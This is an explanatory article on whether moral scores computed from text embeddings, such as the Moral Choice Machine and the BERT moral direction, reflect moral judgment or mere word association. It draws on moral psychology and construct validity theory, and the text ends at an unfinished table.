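# Do embedding-distance scores measure moral judgment or word association?

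## How a moral score is computed from text embeddings

A moral score is a number that researchers compute from the embedding of a text and read as a measure of how right or wrong an action is. An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word or a text, and texts that people use in similar ways get similar lists. *The Moral Choice Machine* (Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known score of this kind. Its program compares the embedding of a question such as "Should I murder people?" with the embeddings of two answers, "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not", and takes the closer answer as the verdict. The verdict is "no" for murder and "yes" for smiling, even though nobody labels murder as wrong beforehand.

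Such results may reflect moral judgment, the evaluation of an action as right or wrong based on who did what to whom, why, and with what result. Or they may reflect lexical association, a link between words used in similar contexts, regardless of what the whole sentence means. The calculation matters to this question because it limits what information can affect the score.

Studies differ in what they measure. Some measure distances between text embeddings. Others look for directions in a language model's hidden states, which are the vectors it computes at each layer for each word of a text. Others collect prompted ratings, which a model gives when asked how wrong an act is. A finding from one kind of study can't be assumed to hold for the others without further evidence.

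### Embeddings, cosine similarity and correlation

A word embedding is a vector that summarises the contexts in which a word appears. "Surgeon" and "nurse" both appear near "hospital", "patient" and "ward", so their vectors are similar. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) describes one way to obtain the vectors, which is to train a neural network to predict which words occur together and keep the vectors that predict best. Another method, GloVe, starts from counts of how often words occur together. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) used GloVe vectors built from 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text. Each word's vector has 300 numbers, which condense the counts of the other words that occur with it in a ten-word window. The vectors reflect only these statistics,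 not direct experience of the world. Caliskan and colleagues took their results as support for the distributional hypothesis in linguistics, that a word's contexts capture much of what people mean by its meaning.

Single-word vectors are a poor basis for judging actions. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan note in their 2016 draft that all senses of a word share one vector and that the GloVe collection has no vectors for phrases. A moral score needs phrases to distinguish "kill time" from "kill people". Sentence encoders can represent them. The Universal Sentence Encoder, for example, turns any sentence into 512 numbers. It learns partly by predicting the sentences before and after a given one and partly from a classification task with labelled data (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020, *The Moral Choice Machine*).

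To compare two embeddings u and v, researchers usually take their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The dot product u · v multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The length |u| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in u. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, two at a right angle have 0, and two that point in opposite directions have −1. The cosine depends only on the vectors' directions, not their lengths.

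A correlation coefficient answers a different question: whether two lists of numbers rise and fall together. Pearson's r, the version that nearly all this work uses, is

r = Σ(x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) / √[Σ(x − mean of x)² × Σ(y − mean of y)²]

and runs from −1 to 1. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, count values above 0.7 as strong and values between 0.5 and 0.7 as moderate. A high r can still coexist with scores that are wrong in absolute terms. Suppose three actions have moral scores of −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, and people rate the same actions 1, 3 and 5 for acceptability. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every score is negative. Correlation supports a claim about the relative order and spacing of actions, and leaves open where on the scale "wrong" begins.

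### The word embedding association test

The oldest of the recipes comes from social psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words under time pressure, and psychologists infer from the reaction times which concepts go together in their minds. Most people are quicker when flowers share a response key with pleasant words than when insects do. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction time with cosine similarity. Their word embedding association test takes a word w, a set A of pleasant words and a set B of unpleasant words, and computes

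s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive s means that w lies closer, on average, to the pleasant words. To compare two groups of words, the test subtracts the mean s of one group from that of the other and divides by the standard deviation of s across both. This effect size was 1.50 for flowers against insects, compared with 1.35 for 32 human participants. Caliskan and colleagues warn against reading much into the similarity, because the "subjects" in their test are words rather than people.

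The words in A and B are seed words, chosen in advance to define the good and bad ends of the scale. In the draft by Caliskan and colleagues, the pleasant list includes "honest" and "loyal" as well as "rainbow" and "vacation", and the unpleasant list includes "murder" and "evil" as well as "stink" and "vomit". Moral words and merely agreeable or disgusting ones therefore both affect the score, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

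Jentzsch and colleagues turned this test into a first, crude moral score. They merged lists of pleasant and unpleasant words from several psychological studies and scored about 20,000 verbs with the formula above, using word vectors that a neural network had learned from Google News. They called the fifty highest-scoring verbs "Dos" and the fifty lowest "Don'ts". The Dos include "cherish", "thank" and "comfort", but also "brunch" and "sightsee". The Don'ts include "murder" and "torture", but also "rot", "miscount" and "exculpate". Jentzsch and colleagues note that exculpating someone is not an offence. They attribute the verb's place on the list to its link in meaning and context with wrongdoing, which is purely a lexical association.

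### The Moral Choice Machine

To get from words to sentences, Jentzsch and colleagues kept the subtraction and changed what goes into it. The Moral Choice Machine embeds a question q about an action, an affirmative answer a and a negative answer b, and computes

bias(q, a, b) = cos(a, q) − cos(b, q)

In this formula, "bias" is a neutral term for a lean towards one answer. The formula is based on the idea that a fitting answer should lie closer to its question than an unfitting one. A positive bias marks the action as something one should do, and a negative bias marks it as something one should not do.

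As a simplified example, suppose the question has the vector (0.6, 0.8), the "yes" answer (1, 0) and the "no" answer (0, 1). All three vectors have length 1, so each cosine is a dot product. For "yes" it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, and for "no" it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The bias is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the action counts as a Don't. The question is about 37 degrees from "no" and about 53 degrees from "yes".

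Subtracting the answers first gives the same number. "Yes" minus "no" is (1, −1), and the dot product of the question with (1, −1) is again −0.2. So the Moral Choice Machine in effect measures how far the question lies along a line from "no" to "yes". The association test does the same with a line from the average unpleasant word to the average pleasant one, provided that all vectors are first scaled to length 1. The two methods differ in their end points and in the Moral Choice Machine's use of whole sentences.

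The wording of a single question could skew the result. Schramowski and colleagues note in the 2020 paper that "Is it okay to" and "Is it recommended to" may deserve different answers for the same action. The program therefore inserts each action into ten question templates and averages the ten biases. Three templates begin "Should I", "Shall I" and "May I". The other seven are about whether the action is okay, allowed, recommended, desired, polite, good behaviour or exemplary. None of the ten contains the word "right", "wrong" or "moral", and several concern permission, advice or manners, so the average measures something broader than moral wrongness.

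Smiling scores 0.348 and harming −0.730 in the 2019 paper, compared with 0.034 and −0.073 in the 2020 paper. The earlier abstract describes a sum over the templates and the later one a mean, which would account for the factor of ten. In the 2019 figures, the fifty Dos average −0.007 and the fifty Don'ts −0.369. Jentzsch and colleagues put the border between the groups at about −0.2, so an action with a score of −0.1 would fall on the acceptable side. Zero is not the dividing line on the 2020 scale either.

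The encoder also affects what "sentence level" means. For most of the 2020 experiments, Schramowski and colleagues used the version of the Universal Sentence Encoder with a deep averaging network. This network first averages the vectors of the words and word pairs in a sentence, which discards most information about word order before any further processing. The researchers report only minor differences in the scores when they instead used a transformer, which processes each word in light of the others.

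### The moral direction

The Moral Choice Machine accepts only questions with matching answers. Later in 2019, the same research group proposed a way around this limit in *BERT has a Moral Compass* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2019). They borrowed an idea from Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, who had found a single line in a word embedding that accounts for most of the difference between paired male and female words. Morality might have a similar line, called a moral direction, along which texts run from wrong to right.

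The full construction appears in the 2021 paper. Schramowski and colleagues started with 54 verbs. They took the positive and negative ones from the results of the Moral Choice Machine and added neutral ones in between. They put each verb into the question templates, embedded the questions with a sentence encoder that builds on the language model BERT, and averaged the vectors, so that each verb became one point in a space of many dimensions. Next came principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the line along which a cloud of points spreads out most. In symbols, with v for the vector of a verb, it picks the vector m of length 1 that makes

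Σ [m · (v − mean of v)]²

as large as possible. The first principal component m is their moral direction. Any new phrase with embedding u then receives the score

score(u) = u · m

which is its position along the line. Finally they divided all scores by the largest absolute value in the set, that of "kill people", so that the scale runs from −1 to 1. "Greeting" comes out at 0.8, "killing time" at 0.4, "eating meat" at −0.6 and "killing people" at −1.0 by definition. Read literally, eating meat lies six tenths as far towards the bad end as killing people.

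Principal component analysis takes 54 points, with no labels for right and wrong, and returns the direction in which they vary most. It does not determine which end is the good one, since m and −m fit equally well. The moral content comes from the people who selected the verbs. A set that runs from "murder" and "slaughter" to "compliment" and "smile" will probably vary most between hostile and friendly acts, while other verbs can yield a direction with little relation to human opinion. The first principal component accounts for 25.64 per cent of the variance among the seed verbs, though Schramowski and colleagues call this the majority. They argue that this component carries the essential information, because its scores agree with survey answers and those of the other components do not.

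### The semantic axis

A fourth recipe is simpler than principal component analysis and remains in use. The researcher averages the vectors of a set of virtue words, averages those of a set of vice words, and subtracts:

axis = mean of virtue vectors − mean of vice vectors

The score of a word w is cos(axis, w). If all the seed vectors have length 1, this score ranks words in the same order as the association test, because the two scores then differ only by a constant factor, the length of the axis.

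Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, applied an embedding score to the reasons that language models give. The study draws on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In the main part of the study, Kirgis showed models short scenes, such as a student copying a classmate's answers, and had them rate the wrongness from 0 to 4. Kirgis then used the embedding score only to measure the models' one-sentence justifications. To compute it, Kirgis built an axis for each foundation from a published dictionary of virtue and vice words, took the cosine of every word in a justification with that axis, subtracted a baseline, squared the result and averaged over the words.

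Squaring removes the sign, so with a baseline of zero, a word at 0.2 and a word at −0.2 both contribute 0.04. A justification full of kindness and one full of cruelty can therefore reach the same "intensity" on the care axis. Kirgis found that models from xAI used the language of care and fairness less than those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That finding is about how strongly the vocabulary of these topics marks a text, and it does not show whether the text favors care over cruelty or fairness over unfairness.

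Whole sentences can also define an axis. In *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?*, Fitz (2023) built a fairness dimension by adding up the differences between the embeddings of five pairs of opposed statements. Each embedding was a list of 1,536 numbers from a model related to GPT-3.5. One pair was "it was beneficial" and "it was harmful". Another was "it was joyous" and "it was sad", although joy and sadness have no obvious connection with fairness.

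### From embeddings to hidden states

Researchers can also subtract averages inside a language model. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, explain that a model has a hidden state for every token of a prompt after every layer, and that its answer comes from the hidden state of the last token. To find a moral direction, a researcher feeds the model descriptions of good and bad actions, records the hidden state at a fixed position and layer, and subtracts the mean for the bad actions from the mean for the good ones. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) computes such differences at two positions, the end of a passage of moral history and the last token before the response, then selects the candidate that best steers the model on validation examples. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for each moral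 foundation at every layer by contrasting it with the other foundations, so its directions separate moral topics but may not separate right from wrong. An advantage of these directions over distances between finished embeddings is that a researcher can add one to a hidden state, or remove it, and test whether the model's answer changes.

### What the authors claimed and disclaimed

The researchers who developed these scores made claims of varying strength, sometimes within one paper. Jentzsch and colleagues concluded that bodies of text contain "recoverable and accurate imprints of our social, ethical and even moral choices", which is a claim about text and the people who wrote it. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that machine learning can extract "deontological ethical reasoning", meaning reasoning by rules about which acts are required, permitted or forbidden. Their evidence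 does not support that claim. Their main statistical check found a correlation of 0.73 over the hundred verbs between the Moral Choice Machine and the association test. This shows that two embedding scores agree, but neither calculation includes a step that could be called reasoning from a rule.

In the 2020 paper, Schramowski and colleagues broadened the scope and were more open about the score's faults. They retrained the encoder on news, books from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century, and religious and constitutional texts, and presented the score as a tool for tracing moral attitudes across periods and cultures. They also conceded that its ranking of very different actions is questionable, since eating animal products scored worse (−0.061) than killing people (−0.047). The score seemed more reliable to them for comparing variants of one action, such as killing time and killing people.

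By 2021 Schramowski and colleagues had made the position explicit. They attributed the models' "human-like biases of what is right and wrong to do" to the unknown group of people who produced the training text. They said they did not aim to show that language models "understand" morality, and that the models' output does not establish what is actually right and should not be used as advice. On this account the score captures norm knowledge, information about what a community approves or condemns, which a system can hold without endorsing it. This disclaimer is in tension with some of the group's other work. Their paper on BERT's moral compass had referred to "the underlying ethical and moral values of the machine", and the 2021 paper itself uses the direction to steer another model, GPT-2, away from toxic text.

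Fitz concluded without qualification that GPT models acquire an understanding of fairness during training. The evidence is a map on which fair and unfair sentences fall into separate regions. Fitz made the map by sorting the sentences along the fairness axis and then clustering them, so the axis helped produce the separation. The map would look much the same if the model only separated sentences about benefit and reward from sentences about harm and punishment, without any grasp of why an outcome is fair.

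## What would count as judgment and what as word association

Fitz's map of fair and unfair sentences fits more than one account of what the embeddings contain, and so do the other scores described above. To choose between the accounts, a researcher needs phrases for which they predict different scores.

### Four readings of a moral score

On the lexical association reading, a score depends on which words a phrase contains and which words they usually appear with, regardless of how the phrase combines them. On the valence reading, it depends on how pleasant or unpleasant the whole phrase is. "Recover from cancer" describes a welcome event with an unpleasant word. Wang, Xue and Greenwald (2019), in *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?*, give an opposite example, "This rose is not beautiful at all", an unfavourable statement that contains favourable words. A score that measured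 only association would rank the rose sentence above "recover from cancer", while a score that measured valence would reverse the order.

On the norm knowledge reading, the score records what a community approves or condemns. An anthropologist who sees nothing wrong with eating pork can still learn that a community forbids it and predict which meals its members will condemn. Such a score should follow the community's rules even when a forbidden act is enjoyable and the words for it are pleasant.

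Of the four readings, moral judgment is the most demanding because it requires the score to change with who did what to whom, why, and with what result. A real score can mix all four, so it is useful to ask how much each contributes.

### What moral psychologists count as a judgment

Even in research on people, "moral judgment" covers several things. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, defines moral judgments as the evaluative judgments people make in response to the violation of a moral norm, and sorts them into four classes. Evaluations divide things into good and bad, apply to almost anything, and begin within 300 to 600 milliseconds. Norm judgments state what is permitted, required or forbidden, usually before anyone acts. Wrongness judgments are about an intentional act someone has performed, and depend partly on the person's mental states. Blame judgments, the most complex, also depend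 on causation, the person's reasons, and whether they could and should have prevented the outcome.

The Moral Choice Machine fits none of these classes neatly. Most of its question templates call for a norm judgment ("Is it allowed to"), but its output is graded, like an evaluation. In a billion-word corpus of American English, Malle found that "bad" turned up 216 times more often in graded phrases such as "how bad" than in categorical ones, while for "permissible" and similar words the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.5. A score of −0.6 for eating meat therefore makes sense as a degree of badness but is harder to interpret as an answer to whether eating meat is allowed.

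Something can also be bad without being morally wrong. Breaking your own leg is bad, but only breaking someone else's is morally wrong. In 100 randomly drawn uses of "morally wrong", Malle found only one that arguably described unintentional behavior. Whether an act is wrong also depends on the reasons for it. A father who hurts his daughter does wrong, unless he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot to prevent an infection.

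Fiery Cushman (2015) describes moral judgment as sensitive to mental states, actions and consequences. How much each one matters depends on the question. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, report that participants in Cushman's 2008 experiments judged an act wrong mainly to the extent that the agent wanted harm and believed it would happen, whether or not it did. The actual outcome mattered much more when the question was about blame or punishment. In Cushman's explanation, judgments of wrongness rely on a process that responds to intentions and beliefs, while judgments of blame and punishment also rely on a second process that responds to who caused the harm.

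Experiments that vary intention and outcome separately provide a ranking against which a moral score can be tested. According to Malle, people's judgments grow more severe from no violation to an accident, then to a failed attempt, then to a successful intentional violation. The middle two cases help distinguish judgment from word association. Suppose one nurse gives a patient the wrong drug by mistake and the patient dies, and another gives the wrong drug on purpose and the patient recovers. People judge the failed attempt to be more wrong, but a score that tracks word association or valence should rate the accident as worse, because it has the worse outcome and is described in grimmer words.

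People do not always give intention the same weight. Kupfer and colleagues note that children of about three often blame accidental and intentional harms equally, and that adults under mental load judge accidents more harshly. The weight of intention also varies with culture, the kind of offence and the relationship between the people involved. A score that ignored intention would therefore resemble some human judgments, but it would still be a poor measure of what adults usually mean by "wrong". A score that also ignored causation and justification would hardly count as a measure of moral judgment.

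The psychologist Elliot Turiel drew another distinction, between moral and conventional rules. Children in this research typically say that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school is wrong only if a rule forbids it. People seem to treat moral rules as holding regardless of authority, and they justify these rules by pointing to harm, fairness or rights. A score that placed hitting and wearing pyjamas on the same scale, and responded to the teacher's permission in the same way for both, would be measuring disapproval in general.

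Not everyone accepts that moral judgments are a distinct kind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites Émile Durkheim's view that morality is simply the enactment of a society's rules, in which case moral judgment would differ little from knowledge of norms. *The Moral Domain* (2025) gives the main role to intuitive perceptions of harm, which differ across cultures. Sackris and Larsen, in *Are there "Moral" Judgments?*, argue that any definition of moral judgments as a distinct type is likely to fail. Evidence is also mixed on whether people use moral terms interchangeably. Malle cites an experiment in which 65 per cent of participants thought it permissible to divert a runaway train so that it killed one person and spared several. If "wrong" simply meant "not permissible", about 35 per cent of a second group should have called the diversion wrong, but 49 per cent did. In another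 study, ratings of "wrong", "forbidden", "inappropriate" and "blameworthy" were nearly the same. It is safer to test whether embedding-distance scores are sensitive to intention, causation, justification and authority, and to let the results determine whether they are labelled moral judgment.

### What each reading predicts

Zero does not reliably separate good actions from bad ones on these scales, so the predictions below are about rank. "High" means near the good end of a varied list of actions, and "low" means near the bad end.

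| Phrase | Lexical association | Valence | Norm knowledge | Moral judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kill time | low, because of "kill" | middling | acceptable | acceptable |
| kill people | low | low | low | low, but higher with a justification |
| help a thief | middling: "help" raises it, "thief" lowers it | middling | low, as aid to a criminal | depends on what the help is for |
| do not steal | low, close to "steal" | low or middling | high | high |
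| amputate a limb to save a life | low or middling | low | high | high |
| treat friends to a lovely dinner with money from the charity box | high | high | low | low |
| wear pyjamas to the office | middling | middling | low | acceptable, unless it wrongs someone |

The pair that researchers cite most often, "kill time" and "kill people", is the least useful for telling judgment from word association. "Kill time" scored far better on the moral direction of Schramowski and colleagues, so the score doesn't depend on the verb alone. But "kill time" is a stock phrase, common in writing about waiting rooms and card games. An encoder that has learned which words usually appear near the whole phrase would separate the two without any information about harm.

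The amputation and the charity dinner are more informative because the emotional tone of the words conflicts with the moral status of the act. A score that ranks the dinner above the amputation is behaving like a measure of valence or association. The reverse order would favor one of the other two readings, though a single success could still be luck. For example, surgeons' amputations may appear in text alongside words of gratitude and relief. The evidence is stronger if the amputation's score drops sharply when the purpose changes to punishing a prisoner and the other words stay the same.

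The phrase "help a thief" leaves out what someone would want to know before judging the act. The help may be with carrying off a television or with finding a job after prison. Evidence of moral judgment would come from how far the score moves, and in which direction, when that detail is added. A strongly positive or negative score for the phrase alone is slight evidence against moral judgment.

Norm knowledge and moral judgment are the hardest to tell apart. A full record of a community's norms includes its exceptions for surgeons and its leniency about pyjamas, so a system with that record could match human judgment on all seven phrases. The two readings diverge in cases nobody has written about, or where the recorded norms are themselves objectionable. Anti-Roma prejudice is common in much of Europe, and in some areas a majority holds it. A score that tracked the norms of those areas would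 rate turning away a Roma tenant as acceptable. Someone who weighed the harm and the lack of any justification could judge it wrong, as dissenters there do.

A score alone can't show endorsement. *Modern Moral Psychology* (Malle and Robbins, 2025) lists moral behavior and moral judgments as separate objects of study, and Malle notes that people give different patterns of answers when asked what they would do than when asked what is permissible.

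### The argument from word use

A short argument appears to settle the matter without any experiment:

1. Distances between embeddings reflect patterns of word use.
2. Patterns of word use do not determine what is right or wrong.
3. So distances carry word association only.

The first premise is true by construction of word vectors such as GloVe. It is most damaging where an encoder represents a phrase by the plain average of its word vectors. If the vectors are v₁ to vₙ and the moral direction is m, then

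score = m · (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n = (m · v₁ + … + m · vₙ)/n

If a phrase's score is the average of its words' scores, each word contributes a fixed value, whatever the other words are. With invented scores of 0 for "do", −0.15 for "not", 0.6 for "help" and −0.6 for "steal", "do not help" scores 0.15 and "do not steal" scores −0.25. "Do not help" will score higher whenever "help" scores above "steal", because the two phrases share their other words. Adding "not" can therefore shift both scores but can't reverse their order. Such a score also can't distinguish "a thief robs a nurse" from "a nurse robs a thief", because both contain the same words.

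Most encoders do more than this. Even the averaging version of the Universal Sentence Encoder includes word pairs, so "not steal" can have its own vector. Transformers capture more of how words combine, and training on labelled data adds people's decisions about whole sentences to the word statistics. For these encoders, "patterns of word use" has to include how a sentence's meaning depends on its parts, which makes the premise much less restrictive. Experiments with reworded scenarios can test how much of that meaning affects a given score.

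The second premise combines two claims. If "right and wrong" means what is actually right, the premise is sound. A large body of text from a slaveholding society would record wide approval of slavery, and no calculation on that text would show that the approval was mistaken. But a psychological measure is meant to capture what people judge to be right, and text contains a good deal of information about that. People write down laws, commandments, apologies and advice, and they write that an injury was an accident or that a surgeon had no choice. The premise therefore rules out inferring moral truth from a score, but it doesn't rule out inferring knowledge of norms.

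Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. An embedding learned from word statistics may track more than those statistics, just as the position of a thermometer's mercury carries information about temperature without determining the weather. The argument infers what a score responds to from how the underlying embedding was produced, but only testing the score can show what it responds to. The argument does still affect the burden of proof. Association alone can produce plausible scores for murder and smiling, so plausible scores for such acts are no evidence of anything beyond association.

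Another reply accepts the conclusion but denies that it matters. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that most moral judgment is a quick intuition, which reasoning usually defends afterwards. Malle quotes Haidt's typical respondent: "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes a wider shift away from strictly rationalist accounts, towards ones that give unconscious or heuristic judgment an important role. In one such proposal, which an online *Glossary* of moral psychology credits to Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Liane Young and Fiery Cushman, valence is part of how people judge, because they follow an affect heuristic and judge an act wrong if thinking about it makes them feel bad.

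Experiments on speed lend this some support. Malle describes one in which participants saw single words and decided whether each named a morally wrong action. Nearly 80 per cent could answer in under 500 milliseconds on average. At that speed they mistook 32 per cent of the neutral words for wrong actions and missed 30 per cent of the wrong actions. When they had up to 800 milliseconds, the error rates fell to 10 and 12 per cent. The task resembles scoring a list of verbs by embedding distance, and people can evidently do it with very little thought.

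Someone who sees one person shove another to the ground may immediately evaluate the shove as bad, then change that evaluation on learning that the shove saved the other person from harm. Malle reports that people update judgments of blame within about 2.5 seconds of receiving relevant new information. The intuitionist reply therefore supports comparing an embedding score with a first reaction, the fast evaluation at the bottom of Malle's scheme. But it gives no reason to treat the score as a judgment of wrongness or blame unless the score also changes when the purpose of the shove is given.

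### The dispute over the Implicit Association Test

Psychologists have had a similar argument about what the Implicit Association Test reveals about people. Many white Americans respond faster when they must press the same key for Black faces and unpleasant words than when they must do so for white faces and unpleasant words. Hal Arkes and Philip Tetlock argued in 2004 that this need not reveal prejudice, because anyone who knows the stereotypes of American culture might show the same pattern. The title of their paper asks whether the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson would fail the test.

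Michael Olson and Russell Fazio tested this worry in an experiment the same year. They suspected that the labels "pleasant" and "unpleasant" invite people to draw on what others think, so they replaced them with "I like" and "I don't like". The measured preference for white people shrank. In 2008, Brian Nosek and Jeffrey Hansen set out two answers from the test's defenders. The first was that scores were related to people's own reported feelings and had no consistent relation to their reports of their culture's attitudes. The second was that an association can affect a person's behavior wherever it came from, so it belongs to the person as much as any other attitude does.

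The case for treating an embedding score as judgment is weaker on both counts. Nosek and Hansen could compare a person's test result with a separate measure of that person's attitudes. Word vectors built from web text have no attitudes apart from those of the people who wrote it, so the cultural reading that Arkes and Tetlock had to argue for in people is the natural starting point. The conceptual answer requires a system that acts, and a table of word vectors does not act, though a language model can.

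Wang and colleagues, including Anthony Greenwald, who led the development of the Implicit Association Test, made a related criticism of the embedding version in 2019. They argued that it blends explicit bias, which people express deliberately, with implicit bias, which they may not be aware of. They tried to separate the two in text, using 99 million sentences from English Wikipedia, 100 million from Twitter and two Chinese collections. They used sentences that name a group directly, together with a pleasant or unpleasant word, as a proxy for explicit bias, and sentences that mention a typical example of the group, such as a first name, as a proxy for implicit bias. A sentiment classifier then rated whole sentences as positive, neutral or negative.

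In English Wikipedia, the explicit measure favored African Americans and the implicit one favored European Americans, so the same text can yield opposite attitudes depending on which sentences are measured. The label "implicit" is doubtful, however. Calling a rose ugly is as deliberate as calling flowers ugly, and the method doesn't show that the writer was unaware of the attitude. A firmer conclusion is that a method that looks only at which words occur together can mislead, because it counts a sentence calling a rose "not beautiful at all" in the rose's favor.

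### The dispute over Delphi

The sharpest objection to computing moral verdicts from text concerns Delphi, a language model that Liwei Jiang and colleagues released in 2021. They trained it on descriptions of situations, many from Reddit, paired with crowd-workers' judgments. Delphi writes a verdict such as "It's wrong", so its output is closer to a prompted rating than to a distance between embeddings, but much of the criticism applies to both.

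Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, first object that a snippet such as "stealing money if you are bored" represents a whole situation without the context that might change a person's view. Many of the judgments are also not moral. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", and on drinking coffee it was "you shouldn't" both for Mormons and for pregnant women. This puts health advice, religious rules and ethics on one scale. Talat and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the word "should". "Should I do my homework?" can be a question about the speaker's desires, the speaker's goals or the rules, and only the last could count as ethical. The Moral Choice Machine has the same ambiguity because its two answers both depend on "should".

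Talat and colleagues' second objection is to averaging moral opinions. A crowd's average guess at the weight of an ox can come close to the truth because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Moral opinions can't be checked this way, and their average tends to reflect the status quo. Talat and colleagues argue that ethics develops through debate and dissent, and that language models can neither take part in that debate nor answer for a verdict because they have no communicative intent or agency.

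Jiang and colleagues had described Delphi more modestly, as a model of "descriptive ethics" built from the bottom up from people's judgments of everyday situations. They made no claim to moral truth, and the public demonstration carried a notice telling people not to use its output as advice. Of the four readings, they were claiming norm knowledge. Talat and colleagues answer that a system that issues verdicts on new situations is prescriptive whatever its makers intend. They also point out that Jiang and colleagues wrote of Delphi's "strong moral reasoning capabilities", which goes well beyond description.

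The descriptive defence is reasonable as a claim about measurement. Someone can report a survey result showing that most people condemn an act without condemning it themselves, and the same is true of reporting a model's estimate of that result. Whether anyone should act on the estimate is a separate question, and there the objection about accountability is a serious one. Anyone who uses the descriptive defence also has to say whose norms the model describes. In the datasets behind Delphi that give annotators' backgrounds, most annotators are white and American.

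Delphi also bears on the claim that systems trained on text can't respond to reasons. In examples that Jiang and colleagues chose for a figure, Delphi answered "It's okay" to killing a bear to save your child, but gave negative verdicts on killing a bear to please your child and on exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child. These verdicts change with purpose and proportion, as the moral judgment reading requires, although a few selected cases are thin evidence. Delphi also had the advantage of being trained on situations that people had already judged, which a distance from "Yes, I should" lacks.

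## What construct validity asks of a score

Psychologists developed the theory of construct validity because they needed more than a few selected cases like Delphi's to find out what a test of anxiety or intelligence measures. A construct is a property, such as anxiety, that researchers infer from behavior because nobody can observe it directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of that property.

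### The network of laws around a construct

The simplest way to validate a test is to compare it with a criterion, an outcome already accepted as the thing of interest. An employer who wants to predict sales, for example, only needs to correlate the test with sales. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses tests that lack an adequate criterion. Moral scores also lack one. Human ratings of wrongness are the obvious choice, but raters may misread the question or report how disgusted they feel. Psychology's own instruments are often no better as criteria. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

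For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, which they call a nomological network. Some of these laws connect the construct to other constructs, and at least some must connect it to things people can observe. Their example is an imaginary test X that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. We can use X to predict sweating without interpreting what it measures. But if someone interprets X as a measure of proneness to anxiety, someone else could interpret it as a measure of academic ambition instead.

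In further imaginary studies, X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Average scores are highest among patients with anxiety and lowest among people diagnosed as psychopathic. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which is evidence against it measuring ambition. The case that X measures anxiety rests on the whole pattern, including the near-zero correlations.

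A network for wrongness can draw on findings from moral psychology. Wrongness should rise with the intention to harm, fall when the harm has a good justification, and stay high when a teacher or employer permits the act. A moral score measures wrongness better the more of these laws it follows, and checking that it ranks murder below smiling tests almost none of them.

The people who use a score also have to accept roughly the same network. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one researcher who uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second researcher that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. If wearing pyjamas to the office scored as morally wrong, people would disagree in the same way. Someone who agrees with Durkheim that morality is the enactment of society's rules would count that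 result as a success, while someone who accepts Turiel's distinction between morality and convention would count it as an error.

An analysis of how a score is computed can also be evidence of what it measures. Cronbach and Meehl cite "empathy" tests, in which a judge predicts how another person will fill in a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depend on several general features of how the judge perceives anybody, so they can't show skill at reading a particular person. The proof that a plain average of word vectors can't change the order of two phrases when "not" is added to both is the same kind of evidence, because it rules out one interpretation of the score without needing any ratings.

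Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how much of the variation in a test's scores comes from the construct, rather than simply declare the test valid. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16 per cent, of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for some creativity, 0.60² gives a tentative lower bound of 36 per cent. The construct's share is then between 36 and 84 per cent. For a moral score, phrase length could be used to estimate irrelevant variance in the same way, provided that the longer phrases on the list don't describe worse acts. Unpleasantness is unsuitable because many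 wrong acts are unpleasant, so some of its overlap with the score is legitimate.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) observe that every test combines a trait with a method, and that both affect the result. Differences in scores that come from the method are called method variance. For example, Edward Thorndike noticed in 1920 that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voice quality correlated at 0.63, which is implausibly high for such different traits. A rater's general impression of a teacher had probably influenced both ratings.

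To separate trait from method, researchers need to measure at least two traits with at least two methods. The following table gives invented numbers for a case in which researchers have measured the wrongness and the unpleasantness of several hundred actions, once with embeddings and once by asking people. Higher values mean more wrong or more unpleasant, and the figures in brackets are reliabilities.

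| | Wrongness, embedding | Unpleasantness, embedding | Wrongness, human rating | Unpleasantness, human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
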